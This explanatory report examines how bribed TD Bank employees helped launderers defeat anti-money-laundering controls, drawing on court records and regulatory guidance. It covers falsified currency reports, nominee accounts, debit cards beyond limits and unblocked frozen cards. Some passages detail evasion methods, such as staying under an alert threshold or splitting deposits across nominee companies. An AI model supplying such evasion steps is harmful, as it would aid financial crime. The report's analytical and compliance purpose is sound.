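# Bribed bank staff and automated anti-money-laundering controls

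## How banks divide money-laundering checks between software and staff

Money laundering makes criminal proceeds look like lawful money. A drug seller might put cash into the account of a company that claims to trade in phones, move it through several more accounts to make it hard to trace, and then use it to buy a house or pay a supplier abroad. Nobody knows precisely how much money is laundered, but *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) cites United Nations officials for an estimate of 2.1 to 4 per cent of the world economy. Much of the money passes through banks, so governments require banks to know who their customers are and to report suspicious activity.

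Banks meet that duty with both software and staff. Software checks millions of payments against rules. Employees open accounts, enter the facts the rules depend on, lift blocks and decide what to report. Launderers have sometimes bribed these employees. An insider is a bank employee who knowingly helps an outsider get past the controls. Court records describe insiders at TD Bank in the United States, and prosecutors allege that others worked at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank. Whether automation has moved the weak point to the remaining staff depends on which steps they still handle and what each of them can change.

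### Legal duties of a US bank

The main American statute, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, requires every bank to run an anti-money-laundering programme. The U.S. Department of Justice's charges against TD Bank's parent company, *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), list the minimum requirements for such a programme: internal policies and controls, an officer in charge, staff training, an independent audit, and checks on customers in proportion to the risk they pose.

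Banks must also file two kinds of report with the government. The currency transaction report, or CTR, follows a fixed rule. A bank must file one within 15 days for any cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, and must add together the cash that one person pays in on the same business day. The form must name both the person who physically carries out the transaction, called the conductor, and whoever the transaction is for.

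Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) requires judgment. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, sets out when a bank must file one. A bank must usually file when transactions total $5,000 or more and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve laundering, evade the reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. For insider abuse, meaning crimes by its own people, the bank must file a SAR whatever the amount.

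Some of this may change soon. In April and July 2026, federal agencies proposed new programme rules that would push banks to focus on riskier customers. These were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury was also considering higher reporting thresholds. In November the Treasury proposed a rule on verifying the owners of business customers, with comments due by 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026).

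### One customer, from account opening to closure

A man might bring a student to a branch to open an account for a new company that sells phone accessories. The student signs as the company's owner, but the man, who signs nothing, will control the money. This is a nominee account, which is held in one person's name and run by another.

When a customer applies for an account, software compares names with sanctions lists and turns the answers on the application into a risk rating. Jensen and Iosifidis describe the rating as a function that takes a customer's recorded features and returns a grade such as low, medium or high. Banks often use the grade to decide how often to check the customer again. But the features come from an employee, who talks to the customer, looks at the passport, judges whether the customer really runs a company, and enters the line of business. A corrupt employee can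 waive the passport check, open the account with nobody present, or record a business that gets a lower rating. Every later control may then work as designed but rely on false information.

The following week the man comes back alone with $14,000 in cash. The bank's software can total the day's cash and prepare the CTR, but the ledger doesn't record who brought the money in, so the teller has to supply the conductor's name. If the teller names the student instead, the report is on time and looks complete but is no use for finding the man. This takes very little effort. At TD Bank the form was pre-filled with the account holder's details, and the U.S. Department of Justice found that employees regularly named nobody else.

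The teller may also find the whole visit odd. Banks let staff report such observations to internal investigators, which TD Bank's staff did through a form called an unusual transaction referral (UTR). Investigators would be unlikely to learn some facts any other way. The Justice Department gives the example of a third party who regularly transacts in other people's accounts. Withholding a referral is the easiest favour for an insider to grant, because it requires no action, and the files don't show whether an employee withheld one deliberately or never thought to make it.

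From here on, the man keeps his deposits small, and they are checked by the transaction monitoring system, software that tests payments against rules. Each rule, with its thresholds, is called a scenario. When a payment or pattern of payments matches a scenario, the system produces an alert for staff to review.

In an example based on the FFIEC's sample figures, a bank's system raises an alert when a customer's cash deposits, each below $10,000, add up to $30,000 or more within 15 days. A man pays in $3,000 on ten business days in a row. No single deposit requires a currency transaction report (CTR), but the tenth brings the total to $30,000 and raises an alert. If he had stopped at nine, the total would have been $27,000 and there would have been no alert. He would also have avoided one by splitting the deposits evenly between two companies with different nominees, because each would show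 only $15,000, unless the bank's records linked the companies through, for example, a tax number. An employee who knows the threshold could therefore sell that information, and an employee who enters the details that would link the companies could take a bribe to leave them out.

A person also chose the $30,000 threshold. The FFIEC expects managers to be able to explain their thresholds, test them periodically and restrict who can change them. Changes should generally go through the compliance officer or senior management. If a threshold is too low, staff have to review many honest customers, and a threshold poorly matched to the payments it monitors may catch nobody. TD Bank, for instance, added payments by Zelle, a US person-to-person transfer service, to two wire-transfer monitoring scenarios with five-day thresholds of $9,000 and $10,000, even though its personal customers could send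 at most $10,000 by Zelle in thirty days.

An analyst opens the alert on the tenth deposit, reads the account history and customer file, perhaps searches the web, and either closes the alert or passes it to a person or committee with authority to file a SAR. Deposits near $10,000 are not enough on their own to justify filing. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that the bank must have reason to suspect the customer arranged the deposits to avoid the report required above that amount. This practice, known as structuring, is itself illegal. The bank therefore has to judge the customer's purpose, and FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". It directs examiners to review the bank's process and generally not to challenge individual decisions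 unless a failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

A corrupt analyst can therefore close an alert by writing that steady cash is what one would expect from a phone shop. She may not even have to give a reason. The examiners' manual advises banks to record why they did not file a report, but FinCEN and the bank regulators confirmed in October 2025 that no law requires this, and that a short statement will usually do if a bank does keep such a record. This saves honest analysts time, but it also leaves an auditor less to read when looking for a dishonest one. An analyst can also delay. A bank normally has 30 days to file, but the period starts when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the alert appears, so an alert can wait in a queue for as long as the bank can defend the wait as reasonable.

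If the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), a member of staff writes the account of what happened and can leave a name out. The same employee could warn the customer, which the law forbids. In September 2026, regulators restated what banks may tell customers. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may say that an account restriction or closure relates to suspected fraud, and may ask where funds came from, but may not reveal that a SAR exists.

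After filing a report, the bank decides separately whether to close the account. FFIEC leaves that decision to the bank, and police occasionally ask for an account to stay open so that they can watch it. The software may also have blocked a debit card, which an employee can unblock. Exception handling consists of the decisions left to staff when software blocks, flags or cannot settle a case, and these recur throughout an account's life. Prosecutors say TD Bank insiders unblocked cards and opened new accounts when old ones closed. Even without such help, closing an account there took nearly four months on average between 2018 and 2021. The only exception an employee cannot sell is one to a hard limit, a rule that software enforces and staff cannot override. An employee can ignore a limit that exists only in a policy document.

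### Alert volumes and false positives

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million currency transaction reports, from a population of about 335,000 institutions and other filers. Three years earlier, there were 4.3 million SARs. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 2.6 million of the 4.7 million SARs in fiscal 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

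FinCEN's totals do not include alerts, and banks may not disclose information about their own. Jensen and Iosifidis write that over 98 per cent of alerts can be false positives, meaning that they turn out to have an innocent explanation. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, put the commonly reported rate for rule-based systems at above 90 to 95 per cent. Both pairs took their figures from earlier publications rather than measuring the rate themselves, even though Jensen worked at a Danish bank when the review came out. Part of the reason, according to Nahimana and Gaba, is that transaction data are confidential, the outcomes of reports are subject to disclosure restrictions, and comparison between papers is often impossible.

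For the same number of SARs, a false-positive rate of 98 per cent implies five times as many alerts as a rate of 90 per cent, though people quote the two figures almost interchangeably. If each of the 2.6 million bank SARs began as a single alert, there would be 26 million alerts a year at the lower rate and 130 million at the higher. This estimate is very crude, because some SARs start with a teller's referral and one SAR can draw on several alerts.

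Still, a high rate of false alerts is plausible because laundering is rare. Nahimana and Gaba use simulated data in which about one transaction in a thousand is laundering, a proportion they think mirrors real systems. At that rate, a million payments would include 1,000 bad ones. A rule that caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others would produce 900 correct alerts and 49,950 false ones. Just over 98 per cent of its alerts would be false, even though the rule is not a bad one.

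Tuning a system to avoid false alerts can make it miss more laundering. Nahimana and Gaba tuned a machine-learning model until about nine in ten of its alerts were right. On roughly 1.4 million simulated test transactions, it raised 72 alerts and caught 64 cases. If laundering was as common in the test data as in the whole dataset, there were around 1,400 cases to find, and the model missed about 95 per cent of them. Results from simulated data cannot establish how a real bank's system would perform, but the trade-off is general, so a bank cannot eliminate the need for reviewers simply by tuning its software.

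Bribery may also distort a bank's count of false positives. Authorities give banks little feedback even on the reports they file, as Jensen and Iosifidis note, so a bank seldom learns whether the activity behind a closed alert was innocent. In practice, "false positive" probably means that a reviewer closed the alert. If so, an alert that a bribed analyst closes also counts as a false positive. If the bank then adjusts its thresholds based on past decisions, the bribe may even help reduce alerts from the scenario that flagged the customer.

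### Bribery, negligence and institutional choice

Section 215 of title 18 of the US Code makes bank bribery a federal offence. Govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* prints the section under the heading "Receipt of commissions or gifts for procuring loans", but it covers much more than loans. It applies to any bank officer or employee who corruptly asks for or accepts anything of value, intending to be influenced or rewarded in connection with any of the bank's business. It also applies to the person who pays. The fine can reach $1,000,000 or three times the value of the bribe, according to OpenJurist's copy of the statute, *18 USC 215*. The Federal Criminal Attorneys, a law firm, gives the maximum prison term as 30 years.

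Bank bribery depends mainly on intent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements of Bank Bribery (18 U.S.C. § 215)*, an archived guide for prosecutors, requires proof that the giver acted "knowingly, willfully and corruptly" and meant to influence or reward the employee. The listed elements include neither a breach of the bank's rules nor dirty money. The section could in principle cover a teller who took cash only to move a customer to the front of the queue, but it would not cover an analyst who approved millions in suspicious transfers without being bribed.

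Bored analysts who neglect their checks probably far outnumber bribed ones, though nobody has a count. Senior staff can be inattentive too. According to the Justice Department, a senior compliance officer at TD Bank received regular reports in 2020 that highlighted extraordinary purchases of bank cheques by companies in a laundering network. She told investigators that she had not read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives were also getting them, but she was the only recipient.

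A bank's controls can also be weak because managers budget too little for monitoring, even if no one is careless or corrupt. The US Justice Department charged TD Bank's parent with wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, alleging that executives held compliance spending flat while known gaps stayed open. The charge did not depend on anyone having taken bribes. Examiners also watch for a milder form of this problem, and the FFIEC's checklist warns that a bank should not tailor the number of alerts solely to its existing staff.

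All of these causes can leave the same record. In the phone company example, the analyst who closed the alert after two minutes may have taken a bribe from the customer, or she may have negligently misread the dates. Her department may also have had so few people that two minutes was all anyone could spare, because of a manager's decision made perhaps years earlier. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs evidence from outside the alert file, such as payments to the analyst, messages between her and the customer, or the department's budget papers. The causes also affect one another. A bribed analyst is hardest to spot in a bank where everybody closes alerts in two minutes, and a launderer has less reason to pay for help at a bank whose system would not have raised the alert anyway.

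### How far the controls are automated

People in the industry often call these controls largely automated. Measured by number of payments, that is fair, at least for the payments a bank chooses to put through its system, because staff could not read every transfer. TD Bank's system covered only about 8 per cent of its transactions.

Anti-money-laundering controls look much less automated when judged by who makes the decisions. El Harras and Salahddine (2025) reviewed research on compliance technology in *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law* and found that monitoring still depends on human analysts to examine the warnings and decide which of them matter. They also repeat an earlier paper's judgment that replacing fixed rules with machine learning remains more an aspiration than a reality. Such research dates quickly, and some banks have begun to hand part of the alert review to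 AI agents. But Nahimana and Gaba, writing about mobile money in August 2026, still call rule-based monitoring the operational default, because it is easy to audit and to explain to a supervisor.

Software has taken over mainly the middle of the sequence. Branch employees still supply the facts at the start, and analysts make the judgments at the end. The analysts usually work out of the customer's sight, and a launderer may never learn their names. But he meets the branch employee who opens his account and counts his cash in person, perhaps several times a week.

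## Gift cards for branch staff at TD Bank

On 10 October 2024, two American companies owned by Toronto's TD Bank Group pleaded guilty to federal crimes. TD Bank, N.A., which has more than 1,100 branches along the US east coast, admitted one count of conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, file inaccurate currency transaction reports (CTRs) and launder money. Its parent, TD Bank US Holding Company, admitted two counts, which covered the programme and the reports but not laundering. TD Bank, N.A. was the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*.

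### Penalties and their status in late 2026

The bank's own fine was $500,000, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) also required it to forfeit $452.4 million. Prosecutors calculated the forfeiture by adding the $412.9 million in cash covered by the inaccurate reports to $39.6 million that launderers had moved to Colombia with the help of other employees. The bank's parent agreed to pay a further $1.43 billion.

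Three regulators imposed separate penalties. FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion, which Adeyemo (2024) called the largest civil penalty against a bank in the Treasury's history in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo at Press Conference*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, imposed $450 million, according to its fact sheet (OCC, 2024). The Federal Reserve added $123.5 million, but prosecutors let the bank count this towards the forfeiture, so the headline figures overlap. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) puts the total at more than $3 billion.

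The bank also agreed to five years' probation and outside monitoring. It must pay for an independent monitor who reports to the Justice Department for three years, and FinCEN required a monitor for four years. Prosecutors agreed that the same person could do both jobs. The Justice Department's monitorship will run until at least late 2027 unless the department ends it early.

The OCC's order caps the combined assets of TD's two US banks at $434 billion, which Monitor Daily gives as their total on 30 September 2024. The cap has no fixed end date, according to Banking Dive. TD has brought its assets below the cap by shrinking parts of the business, and American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation* put its US assets at $382 billion after the quarter that ended in October 2025. The cap was still in force in May 2026, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results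 drive bottom line growth for TD*.

On 3 December 2026, TD's chief executive, Raymond Chun, told investors that fixing the bank's US anti-money-laundering controls was still the group's top priority and that he expected management to finish its part in 2027. The bank spent $561 million on this work in 2026 and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027, BNN Bloomberg reports. TD also plans to open 100 more US branches by the end of 2028, if regulators approve.

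### How Da Ying Sze moved the cash

Most of the forfeiture came from the deposits of one man, Da Ying Sze, whom branch staff called David. The main account of what he did is the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document against the bank, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024). Between January 2018 and February 2021, Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through TD branches in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Maine and Florida. Adeyemo described the customers behind more than $400 million of the transactions as criminals selling fentanyl and other drugs.

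Sze first found nominees, who set up shell companies (companies with no real business) and opened TD accounts for them. Sometimes he used an existing account that had never raised suspicion. A sudden change in how such an account was used presumably looked less alarming than a new account full of cash. He was neither the holder of these accounts nor an authorised signatory, so according to the bank's records he had no right to use them.

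He then went to a branch, often with the nominee, and deposited the cash himself. On some days the deposits exceeded $1 million. He moved the money out almost immediately, by wire transfer or official bank cheque. A bank draws an official cheque on its own funds, so the recipient can be paid even if the buyer's account is empty. It also lets a launderer replace a large amount of cash with a single bank-issued document that looks legitimate.

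Sze made little effort to hide this from the people at the counter. On 21 July 2020, a security camera at a branch in midtown New York photographed him handling a $372,000 cash transaction while the account holder sat in the background and took no part. The same day he carried out a $290,000 cash transaction at another TD branch. He bought 14 official cheques during the two visits. He sometimes told employees that he was running business transactions through personal accounts because the fees were lower.

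He gave TD's branch employees more than $57,000 in retail gift cards. He also tried other banks, but he told investigators that TD's rules were by far the most permissive, and he sent TD nearly three quarters of the $653 million he admitted laundering. In February 2022, he pleaded guilty to the laundering, to running an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to bribing bank employees. Four associates pleaded guilty to unlicensed money transmitting.

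### Why the cash reports failed

TD filed reports on Sze's cash. It filed the one for the $372,000 transaction on 30 July 2020, nine days after the transaction and within the 15-day limit. But the report listed the shell companies and their nominee owners as conducting the transaction on their own behalf, and omitted Sze, who had stood at the counter with the money.

Prosecutors counted 564 currency transaction reports that left out Sze, filed on transactions worth $412,876,589 between June 2019 and February 2021, an average of about $732,000 per report. Only 20 reports on the network's accounts contained any sign of him. If these 584 were all the reports on the accounts, about 97 per cent left him out.

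The bank's written policy told branch staff to collect the details of anyone transacting for somebody else, but the form came prefilled with the account holder's details. Unless a teller stopped to ask Sze for identification and entered his details, the form named the account holder instead of him. The charging document attributes the failures to dozens of employees at many branches.

A better computer program could not have corrected these reports from their contents alone. If the nominee had brought in the $372,000 herself, an honest teller would have recorded her as the conductor. Sze brought it in instead, but the teller left the nominee's name in place, so the bank's record showed the same account, amount, date and conductor as it would have if she had brought the money.

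The missing name also makes it harder to connect transactions. If both reports from 21 July had named Sze, a simple search would have found one man handling $662,000 in cash at two branches in a day, using accounts that were not his. Because they did not, an investigator would have had to notice a link between the nominees. The suspicious activity reports (SARs) that TD eventually filed on the network also omitted Sze, and covered only about 70 per cent of the network's suspicious activity. The charging document does not attribute Sze's omission from the SARs to the CTRs, though analysts who relied on the CTRs would not have found his name in them.

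To catch a false entry, a bank needs a second source of information that the same employee does not control. For example, a machine could scan the identity card of whoever hands over the cash, or an auditor could compare a sample of reports with the security footage. TD already had cameras, and after the government began investigating, the bank reviewed hundreds of hours of footage for prosecutors. By the time of the plea, it had also tightened its procedures for identifying conductors and naming them in CTRs.

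Despite the false entries, software could still have flagged the size of the deposits, because the tellers recorded the sums correctly. But TD had switched off its scenarios for large cash activity by businesses. A launderer in Sze's position therefore needs somebody to leave out his name and, separately, the bank to let the amounts pass.

### The case of Wilfredo Aquino

Wilfredo Aquino was an assistant manager at TD's Midtown Manhattan branch. Sze's network laundered more money there than at any other TD branch, and nobody there processed more of its transactions than Aquino, according to the IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* (2026). From 2019 to February 2021, he processed about 1,680 official cheques for the network, worth more than $92 million in total, or an average of about $55,000 each.

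Nearly every cheque came with a cash deposit large enough to require a CTR. Aquino knew that Sze was making the deposits but never named him as the conductor. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because he knew that TD had closed other accounts linked to Sze for suspicious activity, and a colleague had warned him that Sze's activity "looks like money laundering". Even so, in February 2021 he handled three more transactions for Sze through a third party's account, with almost $2 million in cash.

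Over the period he accepted more than $11,000 in gift cards. He pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiring to launder monetary instruments, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. In July a judge sentenced him to 46 months, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey announced in *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*.

Aquino was also an insider, but the 2024 charging document uses that word only for five other employees, who worked for the Colombian scheme. It mentions the gift cards but does not say how many people took them, and it treats the inaccurate reports mainly as the bank's own failure.

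### What the gift cards bought

The government has described what employees did in return for the gift cards in more than one way. The Justice Department's charging document reports Sze's explanation that the cards would ensure employees would "continue processing his transactions". Adeyemo, speaking for the Treasury on the same day, said that tellers accepted the cards in exchange for filing "false or misleading reports". He was drawing on FinCEN's separate investigation and said he would not speak to the Justice Department's case. The announcements about Aquino state more broadly that he took the cards in return for facilitating the scheme.

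Processing deposits and falsifying reports are different services. A teller who keeps processing Sze's deposits gives him access to the bank, which he needed regardless of the reports, and she could still name him on every form. A teller who falsifies the reports keeps his name out of the government's records. If Sze was paying for false reports, the bribes directly corrupted an anti-laundering control. If he was paying to have his deposits processed, the bribes mostly kept tellers willing to count huge amounts of cash, and he may have got the false reports without paying for them.

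The prefilled form makes it hard to accept the Treasury's account as complete. Dozens of employees left Sze off their reports, but omitting the person conducting the transaction was regular practice and took no effort. Aquino received about a fifth of the gift cards by value, which leaves around $46,000 for everyone else over three years. Some of the tellers who filed inaccurate reports may never have received a card.

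On the other hand, a bribe can pay for inaction. An employee who knew who was at the counter might have corrected the form if she had not accepted Sze's gift cards. Aquino's case fits this reading, because he knew who the customer was, took the cards and never entered the name. But it also fits the Justice Department's version, because he kept providing the cheques.

Comparing employees who took gift cards with those who did not could help to show what the cards bought. If those who took cards omitted Sze far more often, the cards probably bought omissions, whereas similar rates would suggest that they probably bought something else. Neither agency's account includes this comparison, and with an overall omission rate of around 97 per cent, there may be little difference to find. It seems most likely that Sze paid for general goodwill and never set a price for a false form.

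### What the guilty pleas can establish

The pleas do not settle the matter either, although the bank stipulated in the plea agreement that every fact in the charging document was true and that it was responsible for what its employees did. In the accompanying statement of facts, it also accepted that the government could have proved those facts at trial beyond reasonable doubt.

That is strong evidence for anything the bank could check in its own files. TD knew which reports it had filed, whose names were on them and how much cash they covered, and it had little reason to exaggerate a figure that determined its forfeiture. The count of 564 reports is therefore about as reliable as any number in this case.

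The bank was in a much worse position to know why Sze gave out gift cards. The agreement says that some of the facts came from third parties and that the government described them to the bank. Sze's explanation of the gift cards is presumably one of these. He may have been telling the truth, but he was a convicted launderer describing his own motives, and no defence lawyer cross-examined him at a trial of the bank. Even if he described his motives accurately, the employees may have understood the gifts differently.

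To be guilty of the reporting part of the conspiracy, the bank had to have acted with the purpose of evading the reporting rules. The bank admitted that purpose, but the law can attribute employees' state of mind to their company, and the charging document does not identify which of the dozens of employees had it. The plea therefore does not show that every teller who left the name out meant to hide Sze.

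The bank also had reasons to agree to the facts. Prosecutors allowed a 20 per cent discount on the fine for its cooperation and promised not to bring further charges over the same conduct. In return, the bank may not contradict the agreed facts in public. If someone authorised to speak for it does so, the bank must repudiate the statement within five business days of a warning or be in breach. Its later silence is therefore not further evidence that the facts are right. The ban does not cover present or former employees defending their own cases, so Aquino could have disputed the account of his conduct, and his guilty plea is much better evidence of what he knew than the bank's plea is.

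### Twelve cents per $1,000

The purpose of the gift cards is uncertain, but their cost relative to the money they helped launder is easier to estimate. For Sze, $57,000 in bribes divided by $474 million laundered is 0.012 per cent, or 12 cents for every $1,000. The rate for Aquino is the same, based on $11,000 in bribes and $92 million laundered. Aquino earned about $6.50 for each official cheque, and the cheques averaged about $55,000.

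The two results are not independent, because Aquino's cards and cheques are part of Sze's totals. Without Aquino, about $46,000 in cards remains against $382 million, again 0.012 per cent. Sze may have handed out cards roughly in proportion to the business each person did for him. The match could also be a coincidence, since the government gives the value of the cards only as "over" a round number.

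The rate for the whole network is probably too low. It divides the value of the cards by all $474 million, including cash handled by employees who took nothing. If employees who took cards had handled only a quarter of the money, the rate on their share would be four times as high, at 48 cents per $1,000. Investigators may also not have traced every card. But even if Sze had spent ten times the known amount, he would have paid little more than a tenth of one per cent of the total.

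The size of bribes relative to the money involved varied widely. Edward Low, a TD employee whose sentence prosecutors announced together with Aquino's, took at least $26,700 in bribes between January and May 2021. He passed confidential customer information to people who used it to steal from accounts, and processed some of their transactions himself. The fraud at TD came to $484,572, so the bribes were about 5.5 per cent of that total, more than 400 times the 12 cents per $1,000 that Sze paid. Low was helping thieves steal from the bank's own customers, whose complaints could have exposed him, while Aquino was serving a man who brought in cash and had no wish to complain. The launderers who moved money to Colombia paid TD employees by the account.

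## Accounts and debit cards opened for bribes at TD Bank

Much of the money from drug sales in the United States is owed to people in Colombia. Launderers can smuggle the cash there or send it by international wire transfer, which a bank may question. At TD Bank, they instead paid the money into ordinary US accounts, gave the debit cards to people in Colombia, and emptied the accounts at cash machines there, often almost immediately. FinCEN had warned banks about this method in 2010, and the U.S. Department of Justice found that launderers used it at TD from 2018 or earlier until October 2023.

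TD appealed to launderers partly because some of its accounts carried no bank fee for withdrawals at Colombian machines. One network withdrew about 70 per cent of the money it moved to Colombia through TD. Because debit cards have daily withdrawal limits, launderers moving millions needed many cards, and they needed accounts in other people's names to stay anonymous. Five TD employees, one in New Jersey and four in Florida, supplied the accounts and cards, often for a fee.

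The charges against the bank refer to these employees only as Insider-1 to Insider-5. The first three are almost certainly three former employees whose later cases closely match their descriptions. Oscar Nunez-Flores was the "sales leader" at a branch in Scotch Plains, New Jersey. Gerardo Aquino worked in Hollywood, Florida, and is a different man from Wilfredo Aquino, who took Sze's gift cards in Manhattan. Leonardo Ayala worked in Doral, near Miami.

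### Two totals of $39 million

Launderers made 194,940 withdrawals from accounts that the five insiders had opened. These came to just over $39 million, or about $200 a time.

The Justice Department gives almost the same total for a single network, which prosecutors call MLO-2. It moved over $39 million through about thirty TD accounts between November 2019 and November 2022. Two of the insiders opened accounts for this network, so the totals overlap. They don't match exactly, because the insiders had other clients and the network got some of its cards from branches that didn't check who was asking. Adding the totals would count some withdrawals twice, and the network may have moved some of the $39 million without the insiders' help. Prosecutors have not published the size of the overlap.

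### Accounts for people who were not there

TD's policy required applicants to come to the branch with original identity documents, but an employee could still open an account without the applicant there. The insider in eastern Florida received strangers' personal details by text message and payments through Zelle, and opened more than a hundred accounts for people who were not present, including one while the branch was closed. Software could easily block account openings outside business hours, but verifying who is in the branch is much harder.

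For a business account, an employee also had to name the "Individual with Control" on a form. On 12 April 2022, Nunez-Flores opened an account for a Florida shell company and named an associate who he knew would not control it. He then gave access to someone not named in the paperwork. The drug enforcement agent Tamara Teller (2023) stated under oath in *United States of America v. Oscar Marcelo Nunez-Flores* that this person paid him about $2,500. Two similar accounts followed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Oscar Marcelo Nunez-Flores*, the three accounts together were used to make 17,210 foreign withdrawals in about three months, roughly 180 a day, and to send $1.7 million to Colombia.

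The client paid $2,500 for anonymity. Nunez-Flores registered some of the shell companies himself, using names his clients sent him, and then opened accounts for them as their banker.

Launderers may not always have needed to bribe staff to open accounts. Some TD branches let MLO-2 present screenshots or photocopies of Venezuelan passports, accepted the same passport for several accounts, or asked for no identification. At branches that lax, a bribe probably secured an employee who would reliably open accounts and could help if the bank later objected.

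### Cards beyond the 15-card limit

TD's policy allowed 15 debit cards per business account, but its systems did not enforce this limit either, and some accounts had more than fifty.

The more cards an account had, the faster it could be emptied. With up to 46 cards on one account, MLO-2 could withdraw 40 to 50 times the daily limit for a personal account. The daily limit was probably a hard limit, since a cash machine would not dispense more. But a hard limit on each card does little to restrict withdrawals from an account when the employee decides how many cards it has. Nunez-Flores ordered about 23 cards for the company above in the names of employees who did not exist, and 25 for another.

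Sometimes Nunez-Flores or a colleague in Scotch Plains, New Jersey, opened an account and an employee in Florida issued the cards. Ayala issued more than 150 cards for six accounts opened in Scotch Plains, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *Former TD Bank Employee Pleads Guilty to Accepting Bribes*. The complaint against him, as quoted by Payments Dive, alleges that he had cards for New Jersey accounts sent to a New Jersey address, which was unusual for a Florida branch. An honest employee issuing the cards might have noticed that something was wrong with these accounts, but Ayala was also taking bribes.

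Enforcing the limit in software would have helped, though perhaps less than expected. It would have held Ayala's six accounts to 90 cards. But Nunez-Flores's 63 accounts had about 628 cards, an average of ten per account, which is within the limit. Some were personal accounts with few cards, which lowers the average. Still, a network that reached a hard limit could have paid a bribe for another account, although this would have meant spending more on bribes and leaving more accounts for the bank to notice.

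### Unblocking a frozen card

The best-documented favour is one Gerardo Aquino did in the summer of 2023. In *United States of America v. Gerardo Fermin Aquino Vargas*, the tax investigator Nicholas Brancato (2024) describes it almost day by day.

On 10 July, Aquino opened two accounts in the name of a 77-year-old Colombian woman, whom Brancato treats as a victim, and issued a debit card for each. On 27 July the bank froze both cards because of possibly fraudulent withdrawals in Colombia. On 3 August a Colombian client of Aquino's texted him a list of blocked cards and marked the woman's as a priority. Aquino phoned the bank's debit card hotline from his branch, on a recorded line, and described several of the flagged withdrawals as "valid". The bank unblocked the cards, and Aquino texted the client to tell him. The group later used the cards to buy flights from Colombia to the United States.

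This is the clearest case of bribed exception handling at TD. The bank's control caught the cards within 17 days of the account's opening. Unlike the 15-card rule, the freeze was real, and the cards stayed frozen until somebody vouched for them. But an employee could vouch for them, and the one who did was working for the people the freeze was meant to stop.

Phoning the customer instead might not have helped. Whoever opens an account for an absent stranger can also supply the phone number, and dozens of Aquino's other accounts used the address listed for the woman. The hotline would have done better to scrutinize the employee who was calling, because someone who regularly vouches for withdrawals made in Colombia by people he has supposedly met in Florida is easier to spot than any one of the customers.

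Nunez-Flores also occasionally unblocked cards, and he could tell clients how the bank viewed their accounts. When TD temporarily blocked one of the accounts in June 2023, he told a co-conspirator that the bank saw the activity as "money laundering".

If TD closed an account for good, the insiders helped to open a replacement, so the launderer lost a few days and paid another fee. Banks can guard against this by comparing new accounts with closed ones, but TD cannot have compared addresses very effectively. *Former TD Bank worker pleads guilty to $4.8M money laundering* (Once, 2026) reports that Gerardo Aquino registered 86 accounts at a single commercial address in Miami, and that more than $3 million left the country through them.

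### What the insiders charged

The known fees ran from $50 to $2,500 per account. In WhatsApp messages, Gerardo Aquino told his Colombian client that he was charging him only $200 and that others paid $500 to $800 per account. He may have exaggerated what others paid, but the $200 price is probably right. He mentioned having supplied 28 cards, which would come to $5,600 at that price, and the client sent him at least $5,600 through Zelle that year.

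The table compares the three men's bribe rates, meaning their bribes divided by the money laundered with their help.

| Former employee | Money sent to Colombia | Known bribes | Bribes per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar Nunez-Flores | $26.9 million | $500 to $2,500 for each of about 63 accounts | $1.20 to $5.80 |
| Gerardo Aquino | $4.8 million | more than $8,000 | $1.70 |
| Leonardo Ayala | $5.5 million | more than $6,000 | $1.10 |

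The range for Nunez-Flores is based on clients paying the usual fee for every account, and it excludes anything extra he charged for cards. About $4.7 million of Ayala's total went through the six accounts from Scotch Plains, which Nunez-Flores probably opened, so adding up the second column could count that money twice. If it is counted once, the three men account for about $32.5 million of the insiders' $39 million.

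All three rates are at least nine times the 12 cents per $1,000 that Sze paid in gift cards. The difference seems reasonable, since a teller serving Sze could leave a prefilled form alone, while these employees invented customers, completed and signed false forms, and took calls from clients for months afterwards. Even so, the highest rate is under 0.6 per cent, much less than many shops pay to accept a credit card.

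The insiders did little to hide the payments. Gerardo Aquino and others received bribes through Zelle in their personal TD accounts. Some of the money came straight from accounts the insider had opened, so TD had records of both the payer and the recipient of those bribes. Over about a year, Nunez-Flores took 37 payments totalling $20,622 from a shell company's account at another bank. He also used two of the launderers' cards to withdraw $1,450 from the cash machine in his branch, then posted cards to Cúcuta, Colombia, with his home address and phone number on the parcel.

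### The 2019 advice to look for "inside jobs"

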